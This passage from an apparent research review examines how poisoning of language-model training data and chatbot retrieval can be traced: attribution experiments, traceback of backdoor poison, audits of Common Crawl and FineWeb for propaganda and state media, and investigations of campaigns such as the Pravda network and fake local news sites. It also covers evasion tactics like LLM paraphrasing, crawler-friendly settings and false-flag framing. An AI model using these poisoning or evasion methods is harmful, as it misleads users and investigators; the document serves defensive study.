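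*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, May 2026) comes closest of these experiments to tracing text in a real corpus. The researchers created FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. Since nothing else on the web mentions these subjects, they knew where a correct answer must have come from. They continued pretraining nine open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and rewritten versions of them. Then they asked each model short questions about the articles and tested whether various methods could find the source of its answer.

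The collection also contained decoys, each of which kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A method based only on text similarity would rank the decoys highly.

The researchers compared three approaches:

- Eleven kinds of text search, which look for documents with similar wording or meaning to the answer, in some cases with the question added.
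- SteerFuse, which combines text search with a comparison inside the model. It records the model's internal activity as it reads each document and measures how closely that activity points towards the words of the answer.
- A trained ranker, which learns from answers with known sources to match an answer to its source and reject decoys. The team trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

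The table shows how often a correct source was among the top ten results, averaged over the nine models. The text search column uses whichever of the eleven methods did best for each model and type of question, though an investigator couldn't know in advance which one that would be.

| How the researchers asked the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
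| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

Even the best method failed more than 80% of the time when the question was indirect. MinHash, which corpus builders use to find near-duplicates, found the source at most 0.1% of the time for the two largest models, because a short answer shares very few word sequences with a full article.

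These results are probably better than an investigator could expect from a pretraining corpus. Ten articles are about 0.3% of the collection, and the same share of a 10-million-document corpus is nearly 30,000 documents. The models were also trained on the FakeWiki text three times, just before the test. The trained ranker learned from thousands of answers whose sources the team knew. To get such answers, a developer would have to plant its own test documents.

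It's also unclear how much the methods reveal about what caused an answer. Ordinary text search accounted for most of the advantage SteerFuse gained by combining its two signals, and the internal signal helped mainly when the researchers had swapped words in the question. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, not proof that it caused the answer. They also counted a paraphrase of the source as a correct result. That makes sense for their purpose, but in a poisoning case a journalist might have paraphrased what the operator wrote.

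A real campaign may also differ from FakeWiki in having hundreds of documents behind one answer. To find them, an investigator would need a list much longer than the top ten, and FakeWiki's main measure doesn't show how many of the documents further down would be innocent.

If a backdoor trigger makes a model produce random gibberish, the output has no meaning to search for. An investigator who knows the trigger could search the corpus for it instead, and might find every poisoned document at once. Influence scores would be most useful when the trigger is too ordinary to search for, or when the documents don't contain the behaviour they cause.

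### Grouping poison by effect or by attacker

Traceback groups documents by their effect on the model, which can differ from grouping them by attacker. In one test, Shan and colleagues tried to confuse the method by planting two backdoors with different triggers but the same wrong label, then putting both triggers in one input. The method placed the poison from both backdoors in a single cluster, because both sets pushed the model towards the same mistake. The team counted this as a success because it was simulating one attacker, but poison from two unrelated attackers with the same aim would presumably have ended up in one cluster too.

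The opposite error is built into the task, because the method is supposed to find only the poison behind the output under investigation and ignore any other attack on the same model. If an operator planted some documents to praise a product and others to smear a rival, an investigator who traced the praise would find only the first set. Tracing the smear would find the second set, but neither trace would connect the two.

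UTrace and FLForensics don't separate attackers either. Both assume that a single attacker controls all the malicious contributors, so they list suspects without indicating who worked with whom. None of these five studies compared the writing style of the poisoned items, and most worked mainly with images.

Within a single campaign, grouping documents by effect has an advantage over grouping them by style, because an operator can have a different model rewrite each document but still needs them all to teach the same behaviour. Shan and colleagues also tested an attacker who tried to split the poison into two groups that the method would treat as unrelated. The attacker could separate the groups only up to a certain distance, apparently because they shared a trigger and a purpose, and precision and recall stayed above 96%. If this result carries over to language models, traceback could group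 documents that a style test would separate.

The resulting list would be a good starting point for other methods. A style test produces far fewer false matches among a few hundred suspects than in a whole corpus, and an investigator would have time to look up the original page and hosting records for each one. But the list doesn't show who wrote the documents. It may also mix the operator's documents with those of people who believed the claim and repeated it, since their documents taught the model the same thing.

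Someone could use traceback to frame an innocent party. Shan and colleagues describe a "false flag" attack, in which the attacker designs a bad output so that the trace leads to someone else's data. Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report bad outputs are honest, and note that a dishonest reporter might try to frame a contributor. With a public chatbot, anyone can submit a complaint. A company could look for a question that makes the model repeat a competitor's marketing, report the answer as poisoned, and let the developer trace it to the competitor's website.

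For this reason, Shan and colleagues would assign blame only if there were a reliable record of where the data came from and a person had checked the result. In shared training, that record might be a contract with a data supplier. For a page in a web corpus, it is often just an address and the date of the crawl, and the investigator must then find out who controlled the address at the time.

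## Audits of real training corpora for known campaigns

In most of those traceback tests, the researchers had planted the poison themselves and knew what was there. Auditors of real corpora start with publishers or campaigns that somebody has already identified, and search for their text in the data that developers use. A planted page can affect a model only if a crawler archives it, the developer's filters keep it, and training on it changes what the model does. Most audits measure only one or two of these steps.

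### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched Common Crawl for web addresses that investigators had already linked to several known Russian and Chinese operations. It describes the search in *Pravda in the pipeline*, from April 2026.

The fastest growth was in pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish propaganda in bulk. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site is easy to crawl, partly because it offers a sitemap, a file that lists the addresses of its pages. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had also begun to rate the site more highly. The site was still adding pages much faster than Common Crawl archived them.

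Common Crawl releases a crawl of roughly 2 billion pages each month, so 40,000 pages would be about 0.0002% of a year's crawls. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, a small model came to favour a brand when 0.001% of its training text promoted that brand. That share is about six times as large, and all of the promotional text made the same point, while the Pravda pages cover many subjects. DFRLab nevertheless expects the pages to skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but it did not measure how many would survive a developer's filters or how they would affect a model.

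DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorised text from these operations. This large open model from Meta has had no post-training, and it continues the text it receives. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its pages.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Completion test |
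|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not possible, since most pages are too recent |
| January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News (RRN), part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No match |
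| News pages of Glassbridge, a network of PR firms that spreads Chinese state media | Pages without article text | No match |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word |

Glassbridge's news pages were empty in Common Crawl because they load their articles with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the reader's browser but that Common Crawl's software doesn't run. The press releases on the same sites don't depend on JavaScript. Llama reproduced one of them almost exactly, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoting a documentary about the Iraq War.

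A long word-for-word completion is good evidence that a model trained on a text, because the model could hardly produce the same article by chance, but the completion doesn't show which site the text came from. The CGTN release also appeared on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may have learned it there.

A failed completion is much weaker evidence. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a model with 6 billion parameters could recite only about 1% of its training data, though larger models recite more. At a rate of 1%, someone who tried 50 articles from the training data would get no successful completions about 60% of the time. DFRLab takes the RRN result to show that a page can be in Common Crawl without reaching a model. That is certainly possible, but the result would look the same if Llama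 had trained on RRN's pages without memorising them.

### When a list of addresses catches the wrong sites

An audit that identifies pages by their domains depends on an accurate list of those domains. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains supposedly connected with the Pravda network and reported almost 2 million matches for 2024 alone.

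Most of these matches were probably ordinary journalism. They go back to 2013, but DFRLab dates the growth of the network's English-language site from 2023. About two-thirds were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known news outlets called Pravda ("truth"). Brandizzi also compared the documents with typical propaganda phrases and estimated that only 2.68% were hardcore propaganda.

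The same mistake could explain another of Brandizzi's findings. In Nemotron, a filtered corpus from NVIDIA, the domains accounted for 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi suspects that the filters struggle to recognise subtle propaganda, but they would probably also rate professional newspapers highly.

### State media in filtered corpora

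Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, also matched web addresses, but they searched FineWeb and FineWeb2, which their builders had already filtered. The study's counts therefore show what a developer might train on. The researchers started with State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control media companies. A language model suggested web addresses for each outlet and people checked them, which produced a list of 1,183.

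The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, was released in October 2026 and contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. An article can appear several times if Common Crawl captured it in more than one month, and removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million articles.

The state-media database includes the BBC and other broadcasters whose editors are independent of the government, so the team separated these from state-controlled outlets. The controlled outlets' share of English-language state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole became a smaller part of the corpus over the same period, so this rise does not by itself show that propaganda's share of the corpus grew. Multiplying the two sets of percentages gives each group's share of all English pages.

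| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, as a share of all English pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of state-media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of all English pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, as a share of all English pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The controlled outlets' share of the corpus rose only slightly, while the independent outlets almost disappeared. Li and colleagues identify two turning points. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. From late 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold because publishers opted out of crawling, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. This withdrawal caused the last and steepest part of the rise in controlled pages relative to independent ones.

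The percentages also depend on which year's ratings are used. The team applied the 2025 ratings to every year. State Media Monitor had just reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled, so its older pages count as controlled too. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. Controlled outlets published almost 60% of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian. A government that publishes in a language with little other text online could therefore strongly influence the text a model is trained on in that language, without hiding anything or intending to poison a model.

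### Matching the text instead of the address

A list of web addresses misses articles copied to unlisted sites. Waight and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing wording. They collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media. They looked for its wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a cleaned corpus made from Common Crawl.

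The team measured the cosine similarity between two documents' runs of five consecutive words and counted 0.2 or more as a match. If no run repeats within either document, the similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the square root of the product of their numbers of runs. Two such documents with 500 runs each would match if they shared at least 100.

The threshold is low because a web page often contains other material around a copied passage. It also catches pages that deduplication would not remove. The two documents in the example have a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, and with FineWeb2's settings, MinHash would flag about one such pair in three million.

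Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs from the corpus. Among pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% showed copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did. Both figures were higher for more similar pairs. Because the sample came from real matches in the corpus, these percentages directly estimate precision.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, to state-coordinated media. The same method matched only 0.13% to Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched state-coordinated media ranged from about 3% to 24%.

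Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. The team's list of domains was probably incomplete, but a search limited to those domains would have missed 88% of the matches.

This is probably the best evidence so far that an investigator can connect documents across unrelated sites in a real training corpus. But the documents are connected by shared wording, which can occur without a common operator. Most matched documents were not full reprints. Many were pages that combined several items, and others repeated stock official phrases that had spread across the Chinese internet. Waight and colleagues compare the effect to data poisoning but think the influence on models has so far been unintentional. So the 3.1 million documents are not a poisoning campaign, even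 though a government wrote or selected the text they resemble.

### From presence in a corpus to an effect on a model

Commercial developers don't disclose the data they train their models on, so the team also used a completion test. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave models the first ten words of each, and counted a phrase as memorised if the model closely reproduced the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for typical phrases from other Chinese web pages.

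Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, reran it with newer models in 2026 and found much higher rates. Stock phrases are a weaker test than whole articles, because a model could have learned them from any page that repeats them. The team also got models to complete some randomly chosen passages from scripted articles, and those completions are harder to explain that way.

Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then received the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare their answers to questions about Chinese politics with those of a version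 that had received only the post-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government in almost 80% of comparisons (50% would mean no change) when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democratic country, while the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was an autocratic state.

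This shows that the text can change a model's answers, but 6,400 is not an estimate of how many documents an operator would need to plant. The model was trained on the articles just before post-training, with no other pretraining text mixed in. A model already proficient in Chinese might also change its answers less.

The evidence about commercial models is indirect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the country 75.3% of the time. For other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The team also compared 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their national language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English.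 Both results are consistent with state media influencing the models, but people who write in a country's language may differ from those who write in English for other reasons. The researchers say that none of their six studies is decisive alone.

### Filtering by subject

Some developers try to remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers did this for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. They first blocked sites on lists of banned domains, such as those of Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

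They then divided the Russian text into 200 clusters, using a program that sorts documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

This method can catch propaganda on sites that nobody has listed. But it filters documents by subject rather than source, so it could remove an independent Russian journalist's report on the war along with the propaganda, and might keep a planted article about vaccines. A developer may accept that loss to get a cleaner model. For an investigator, a cluster of documents about the war is only a starting point.

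### What chatbots cite

Other researchers have examined chatbots' answers rather than training corpora. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, November 2026), written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. The answers came from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews, in response to questions in three languages. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones.

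The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of chatbots' citations of hostile sources, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article on an Estonian blog that monitors propaganda. The chatbots relied much more on openly Russian institutions such as Sputnik and the foreign ministry. They cited bb.lv most, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. The results depend partly on such judgements, since counting only sources owned by a hostile state lowers the figure for Russian answers from 34.6% to 17.8%.

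Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the chatbots search the web and choose sources. Citations of hostile sources did not increase before the election, though a campaign to influence it might have raised them. Although the chatbots could all search the same web, Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers and OpenAI's service did so in 16.8%. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. Propastop suggests this may reflect a change to Claude's search or filtering.

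This is good evidence about retrieval but weak evidence about training, because the chatbots were searching the web as they answered. A model could also have learned a claim in training and then cited a respectable source for it. Most of the checkable answers were accurate, so a chatbot that cited a hostile source didn't necessarily repeat a falsehood.

Chatbots seem more likely to repeat false claims on subjects that few good sources cover. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The test deliberately focused on subjects with few good sources, so the rate doesn't apply to chatbot answers in general. The Index also attributes the problem to retrieval.

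### Campaigns that nobody has listed

Nearly all of these audits needed a list of sources or texts to start from, so they can measure how far known material has spread but can't estimate how many unknown campaigns a corpus contains. An audit based on addresses would miss an operator who registers new domains or plants comments on other people's websites. Matching the wording would find copies on unfamiliar sites, but an operator could avoid detection by having a language model rewrite each copy.

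The Chinese study does suggest a way to extend a list, though none of these audits tried it. An investigator could start with known texts and find unfamiliar sites that repeat them unusually often. They could then check what else those sites publish and whether stronger evidence, such as a shared advertising account, links them.

The audits could also help test the methods in earlier sections. Stylometry and coordination detectors have not been calibrated on text that has passed through a real corpus's extraction and filters, and WorldStateMedia provides such text with the outlet already known. Researchers could hide the web addresses and measure whether a style test groups an outlet's pages together, how often it wrongly joins two outlets that cover the same subject, and whether the results hold in smaller languages. Because an outlet has many writers, this would test whether the methods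 can group documents by publisher rather than by author. It would also be easier than finding a covert campaign, because these outlets publish under their own names and have no reason to vary their style.

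## Investigations of real campaigns and what identified their operators

Auditors can search a corpus for known propaganda sites only because earlier investigators worked out which sites belonged together. Those investigators relied mostly on servers, registration dates and repeated sentences, and they usually needed a name or contact details to identify anyone. Writing style rarely helped them. The main exception is a study of the QAnon conspiracy movement, which compared the style of Q's posts with writing by a short list of suspects.

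Many of these campaigns targeted human readers or chatbots that search the web, and most are not known to have poisoned training data. They are still useful examples of how to trace an operator.

### The servers behind the Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the Pravda network in its two-part report *Portal Kombat* (2024). It started with one French-language site, pravda-fr.com, and from there identified a network of 193 sites. By late 2025, Common Crawl contained about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site.

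The agency first connected pravda-fr.com to four similar sites, which targeted German, Polish, Spanish and English readers. All five used the same server in Russia and had the same page code and design. They also resembled 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine, most of them named after a town followed by "-news.ru". Those sites' servers had IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) in one narrow range. VIGINUM asked every address in the range for pravda-fr.com, and one returned the site, which showed where it was hosted. The agency then used the Pravda sites' addresses to find another 147 sites, the oldest from 2013.

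Each clue has a possible innocent explanation.

| Clue | What it connected | How unrelated sites could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Same IP address | The five Pravda sites | Cheap hosting puts many customers on one server |
| Same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab | The Pravda and "-news.ru" sites | Anyone can copy an icon |
| Same line of code, containing the letters "ZOV" | The 41 sites aimed at Ukraine | A web designer may reuse code for several clients |
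| Same hosting company's network | The Pravda and "-news.ru" sites | The company has other customers |
| Registration within a few minutes | 30 of the older sites, in November 2018 | An agent may register names for several clients |

Unrelated sites are much less likely to share several of these features, and VIGINUM had "a high degree of confidence" that the Pravda and "-news.ru" sites used the same infrastructure. VIGINUM did not give an error rate, but an investigator could estimate one for some clues, such as favicons, because specialised search engines can find every site with a given favicon.

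Stylometry would have been a poor way to group these sites, because they copy all their text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. A style test would tend to sort the pages by their original writers and match them with copies of the same reports elsewhere.

VIGINUM thought language mistakes pointed to an operator who was Russian or at least spoke Russian. An article on pravda-fr.com called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column", and some videos on the network's social media accounts still had Russian titles. These mistakes are weak evidence, because anyone who ran Russian news through translation software might make them.

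### From the servers to a web developer

The second part of *Portal Kombat* names TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea. Archived copies of the network's older sites had TigerWeb's logo at the foot of the page, next to the Russian for "development and technical support". Even earlier copies gave an email address of the company's head. TigerWeb's website also had a page for one of the sites, lugansk-news.ru.

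The logo and email address had disappeared from the live sites, so VIGINUM could find them only in web archives. Because text extraction usually removes page footers, an investigator with only the finished corpus would not have had the clues that identified the company.

VIGINUM was sure that TigerWeb had helped to create and run the network, but it did not know whether the company had a client. It hypothesized that TigerWeb might be working for an unidentified operator linked to Inforos, a group of websites that the US government believes Russian military intelligence controls. The two networks had technical similarities, and both added few sites between the end of 2013 and late 2018. VIGINUM also offered a simpler explanation for the slowdown, which was that TigerWeb's head had taken another job and then set up the company.

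Another clue linked the network to the Doppelgänger campaign, which includes the propaganda site RRN. VIGINUM found 304 automated accounts from that campaign sharing six Pravda articles on X. This suggests that someone in the campaign found the articles useful, but they could have shared them without any contact with the publisher.

### The dispute over the network's purpose

Pravda pages count as poisoned documents only if someone meant them to influence AI. VIGINUM thought the network's main aim was to present Russia's invasion favourably and discredit Ukraine. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes the reposting and translation as an effort to reach more people and get around sanctions. The network could pursue all of these aims without influencing AI. But an article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, argues that state-backed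 sites posing as news outlets often exist mainly to get false claims into AI models.

The network's tiny readership fits the AI theory. The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months in 2023, and that November they averaged about 31,000 visits each. If they were still publishing at the same rate, they received roughly three visits per article. A crawler could still collect every page. However, automated copying costs so little that an operator might continue even with few readers. The sites also ranked well in Google searches for narrow topics, which could attract people and chatbots that search the web.

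The operator can't have started the network to influence chatbots, because its oldest sites were almost ten years old when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But the five sites aimed at Western countries became active in June 2023, and by then the operator could have had AI in mind.

Researchers also disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues put the figure at about 5%, mostly on subjects with few good sources, though they accepted that a campaign might deliberately create such gaps in coverage. The operator's intent can't be inferred from either figure, because chatbots can repeat claims from a site built for human readers, and a site built for chatbots can fail to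 influence them.

Instructions or contracts would be better evidence of intent, as would pages that made little sense for a human audience.

### Fake local news in 14 states

Pages of that kind appeared before the US midterm elections of November 2026. VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, found websites posing as local news outlets, with names such as Wolverine State Report and Peach State Bulletin. The firm first counted 37 sites in six states, according to *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026). VisionHeight later told Johnson that it had found 460 pages and that the operation covered at least 14 states.

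Each state had five or six sites, some presented as news and others as opinion. They repeated sentences like "Candidate X is the stronger choice" hundreds of times, changing the wording slightly for voters who cared about housing, taxes or another issue. The sites cited one another, which made each look better supported. Their settings explicitly allowed the major US AI companies' crawlers, which many news publishers block.

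This is stronger evidence of an attempt to influence AI than anything known about the Pravda sites. The immediate target was probably chatbots that search the web, and VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity had cited one of the sites as its first source. The same pages could also enter a pretraining corpus.

The repeated sentences are good evidence for grouping the pages together. An investigator could replace the candidates' names and the issues with blanks, then search for the remaining text. That would identify a shared template but reveal nothing about the writing habits of whoever made it. If the pages did reach a corpus, deduplication might remove many of them.

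VisionHeight did not name an operator. The candidates the sites favoured are not enough to identify one, because a supporter, a political consultant or a foreign government could have set up the sites to help them. A contractor could also have sold the same software to several campaigns, so different operators could have published matching sentences. Registration and payment records might distinguish between these possibilities.

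*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes fake local news sites of unknown origin that targeted important U.S. House races. ChatGPT's answers drew on these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Their timing and disguise resemble those of VisionHeight's network, but that doesn't establish a connection.

### One source made to look like many

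An investigator can also start with a known operator and follow its material to other sites. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises a study in which the think tank Demos examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions. Demos collected 3,000 answers from five AI models and judged that 16.6% served the operation's aims. The models cited the operation's content through 437 different links.

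Treating those links as independent sources would greatly overstate the support for the operation's claims. But the links don't show that the operation controlled every site involved, since other people may have republished its articles. The researchers also found that 98% of the pages they audited let AI crawlers take unlimited text. This is weaker evidence of intent than the settings on VisionHeight's sites, because many ordinary publishers don't limit crawlers either.

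Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, makes it harder to define a common source. One supplier provides poisoned text, and unrelated site owners serve it from their own sites, which share no infrastructure. This is the reverse of the Pravda network, whose sites shared infrastructure but carried text by many different writers.

An investigator would therefore group the pages differently depending on which kind of evidence they used. Analysis of the text might connect all the pages to the supplier, while hosting and registration records would show many separate owners. Both results would be correct, because the supplier controls what the text says but each owner decides whether to publish it. The owners may know nothing about one another.

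An investigator should therefore report who supplied the text separately from who published it. The site owners bear some blame because they chose to serve the poisoned text, unlike a newspaper with a planted comment. But they didn't write it, and the rest of their pages may be good training data, so a developer would lose less by removing the supplied text than by blocking every site that carried it.

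Matching the text could also catch people outside the project. Someone might copy the supplied text for a different purpose, or mix their own poisoned documents with it so that investigators blame the volunteers. The page code may reveal the connection to the supplier if an owner's page loads the text directly from there, but a visitor might see no sign of the source if the owner's server fetches the text first.

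### Contact details as a link

A scammer's documents usually have to include a way for victims to get in touch. The Dark Sourcery scams, reported in September 2026, involved planted contact details, which may link the documents. These details are part of the payload, the content a poisoned document is meant to deliver, like the command in Hu and colleagues' documents.

A phone number can connect pages that have different styles, templates and hosts. It also survives paraphrasing, because the scammer needs the correct number to receive calls. A simple text search finds every exact copy, but finding other copies requires trying different spacing and country codes. In a finished corpus, a phone number is therefore likely to be more useful than a server address. Email addresses are less reliable because some corpus builders replace them with placeholders to protect privacy.

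Pages that share a phone number may not all be part of the scam. A news report or consumer forum may quote the number as a warning, so the investigator has to read what each page says about it. Scam pages with the same number might also belong to different gangs, since several gangs can use one call centre and phone companies reassign old numbers. A more careful operator could put a different number on every page, but would have to pay for all of them and keep them working.

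Contact details can also help to name an operator. Phone companies keep records of who rents a number, and web hosts keep records of who pays for a site. The customer may be a contractor or have used a stolen identity, but the records still give the investigator a name to look into, which a style match with an unknown writer doesn't.

### What a model's provider can see

If an operator uses a commercial chatbot to write the documents, the company that runs the chatbot may have better evidence than anyone outside. OpenAI, which reported a takedown in August 2026, can examine activity on its own service. A provider's records can link a text to the account that requested it, and can link two texts with nothing visible in common if the same account requested both.

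Unlike model fingerprints, such records could separate the operator from everyone else who used the same chatbot. They might also contain the operator's instructions. A request for 250 versions of a false vaccine article that will "get into training data" would be direct evidence of intent, which the article alone doesn't provide because its writer may have been mistaken.

The provider still has to connect its records to documents on the web. It could search saved outputs for the exact wording of a suspicious page, but editing or paraphrasing would make the match less certain. A record that an account generated an article doesn't prove that the account's owner published it, because someone else may have copied the text or the owner may have generated it for a client.

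Provider records would not identify every operator. An operator who runs an open model on private computers leaves no records with a provider, and one who divides the work among several companies leaves each with records of only part of the campaign. Account details may also be false. Outsiders can only partly check a provider's conclusions, because publishing the full records would expose private conversations and might show operators how to avoid detection.

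### Backdated articles and forgotten Russian

In *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites* (2023), Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton combined language analysis with publishing records. They downloaded 14,053 versions of 3,447 articles, in seven languages, from RRN and from War on Fakes, a site that publishes pro-Russian "debunkings" of news about the war in Ukraine.

The two sites, RRN and War on Fakes, had published 25 identical articles. Each site published some of them first, so one was not simply copying the other. A program also sorted their sentences into 144 topics, 126 of which appeared on both sites. This overlap is weaker evidence because both sites covered the same war and the researchers did not compare them with unrelated outlets covering it.

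The language measurements would not have been enough to group the sites. Both sites used more than twice as many angry words as articles in the New York Times, but that could be true of many partisan sites. War on Fakes was also more negative than the other site and used more colons and question words, partly because its debunkings contained the heading "What's really going on". A style test that included these features might have separated the sites because of their formats.

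The publishing records revealed false dates. Both sites used WordPress, common software for running websites, which numbers articles in order of creation. A publisher can change an article's date, but the number stays the same. If article 620 has an earlier date than article 500, someone has probably backdated article 620 or scheduled article 500 for later.

By this test, 39.4% of the Arabic articles had false dates, compared with about 7–12% in the other foreign languages and 0.2% in English. Two translations appeared 136 days after their stated dates. Heppell and colleagues think the sites translated articles only when a campaign needed them, then backdated the translations to make them look timely. The backdating helps explain how the sites worked but doesn't identify who ran them. The test also requires article numbers, which the researchers got from the live sites and which the text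 in a training corpus would not normally include.

Other mistakes could survive in a corpus. Forty articles still contained Russian text. Two Arabic articles contained the Russian for "the translation is too long" and "save translation", probably copied from a translation program's interface. The researchers concluded that the sites' staff had probably written the articles in Russian and translated them by machine. The publishing schedule also fits a Russian workplace, since output on both sites fell by about 70% in a week that was mostly a public holiday in Russia.

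None of this identified the operator. The company Logically had earlier identified a Russian journalist as the operator of War on Fakes from a name, email address and phone number on the site, and EU DisinfoLab had found a link between the hosting of War on Fakes and RRN. Heppell and colleagues note that Logically did not explain exactly where it found the journalist's details and did not try to connect the journalist to RRN. They considered it probable that the apparent state backing for War on Fakes extended to RRN, which is a weaker conclusion than that one person ran both sites.

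### Named suspects in the QAnon study

Writing style played a much larger part in Cafiero and Camps's *Who could be behind QAnon?* (2023). QAnon grew out of posts signed "Q", which began on the forum 4chan in October 2017 and later moved to 8chan. Journalists and others had suggested several possible writers. Cafiero and Camps compared Q's posts with writing by 13 candidates, whom they identify by first name and initial.

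They counted three-character sequences in samples of 1,000 words and trained a classifier to recognise each candidate. When they held out one sample at a time, the classifier identified the right person for 98% of 282 samples. To look for a change of writer, they then moved a 1,000-word window through Q's posts in steps of 200 words and recorded which candidate scored highest.

Ron W. was the best match for most of the posts. In one version of the analysis, Paul F. was the best match for the earliest posts, made before Q moved to 8chan. Cafiero and Camps concluded that Paul F. could have written Q's first posts and Ron W. the later ones. Both men have denied being Q.

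The 98% accuracy measures how well the classifier recognised more of each candidate's ordinary writing, often from the same source, not how well it could attribute Q's posts. Those posts were short, cryptic and full of questions, and Cafiero and Camps describe them as almost a genre of their own. Overdorf and Greenstadt's tests showed that accuracy can fall by more than half when the known and questioned texts come from different platforms. Nobody had posts in Q's format by the 13 candidates, so there was no direct way to measure how accurately the classifier could attribute Q's posts.

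The study also used a closed list of candidates. Cafiero and Camps say that the result depends on the writer being on that list, and that other people could have taken part. The classifier's scores only rank the candidates and are not calibrated likelihood ratios.

The evidence against Paul F. is particularly fragile. In a second analysis, Cafiero and Camps left out books, interview transcripts and the candidates with very little text. This reduced his material from 74 samples to 24, and his lead in the early posts disappeared. They trust the first analysis more for him because it relied on grammatical words, whereas his most distinctive features in the second were swearwords and racist insults. Their argument is reasonable, but the attribution still depends on whether the analyst includes his book.

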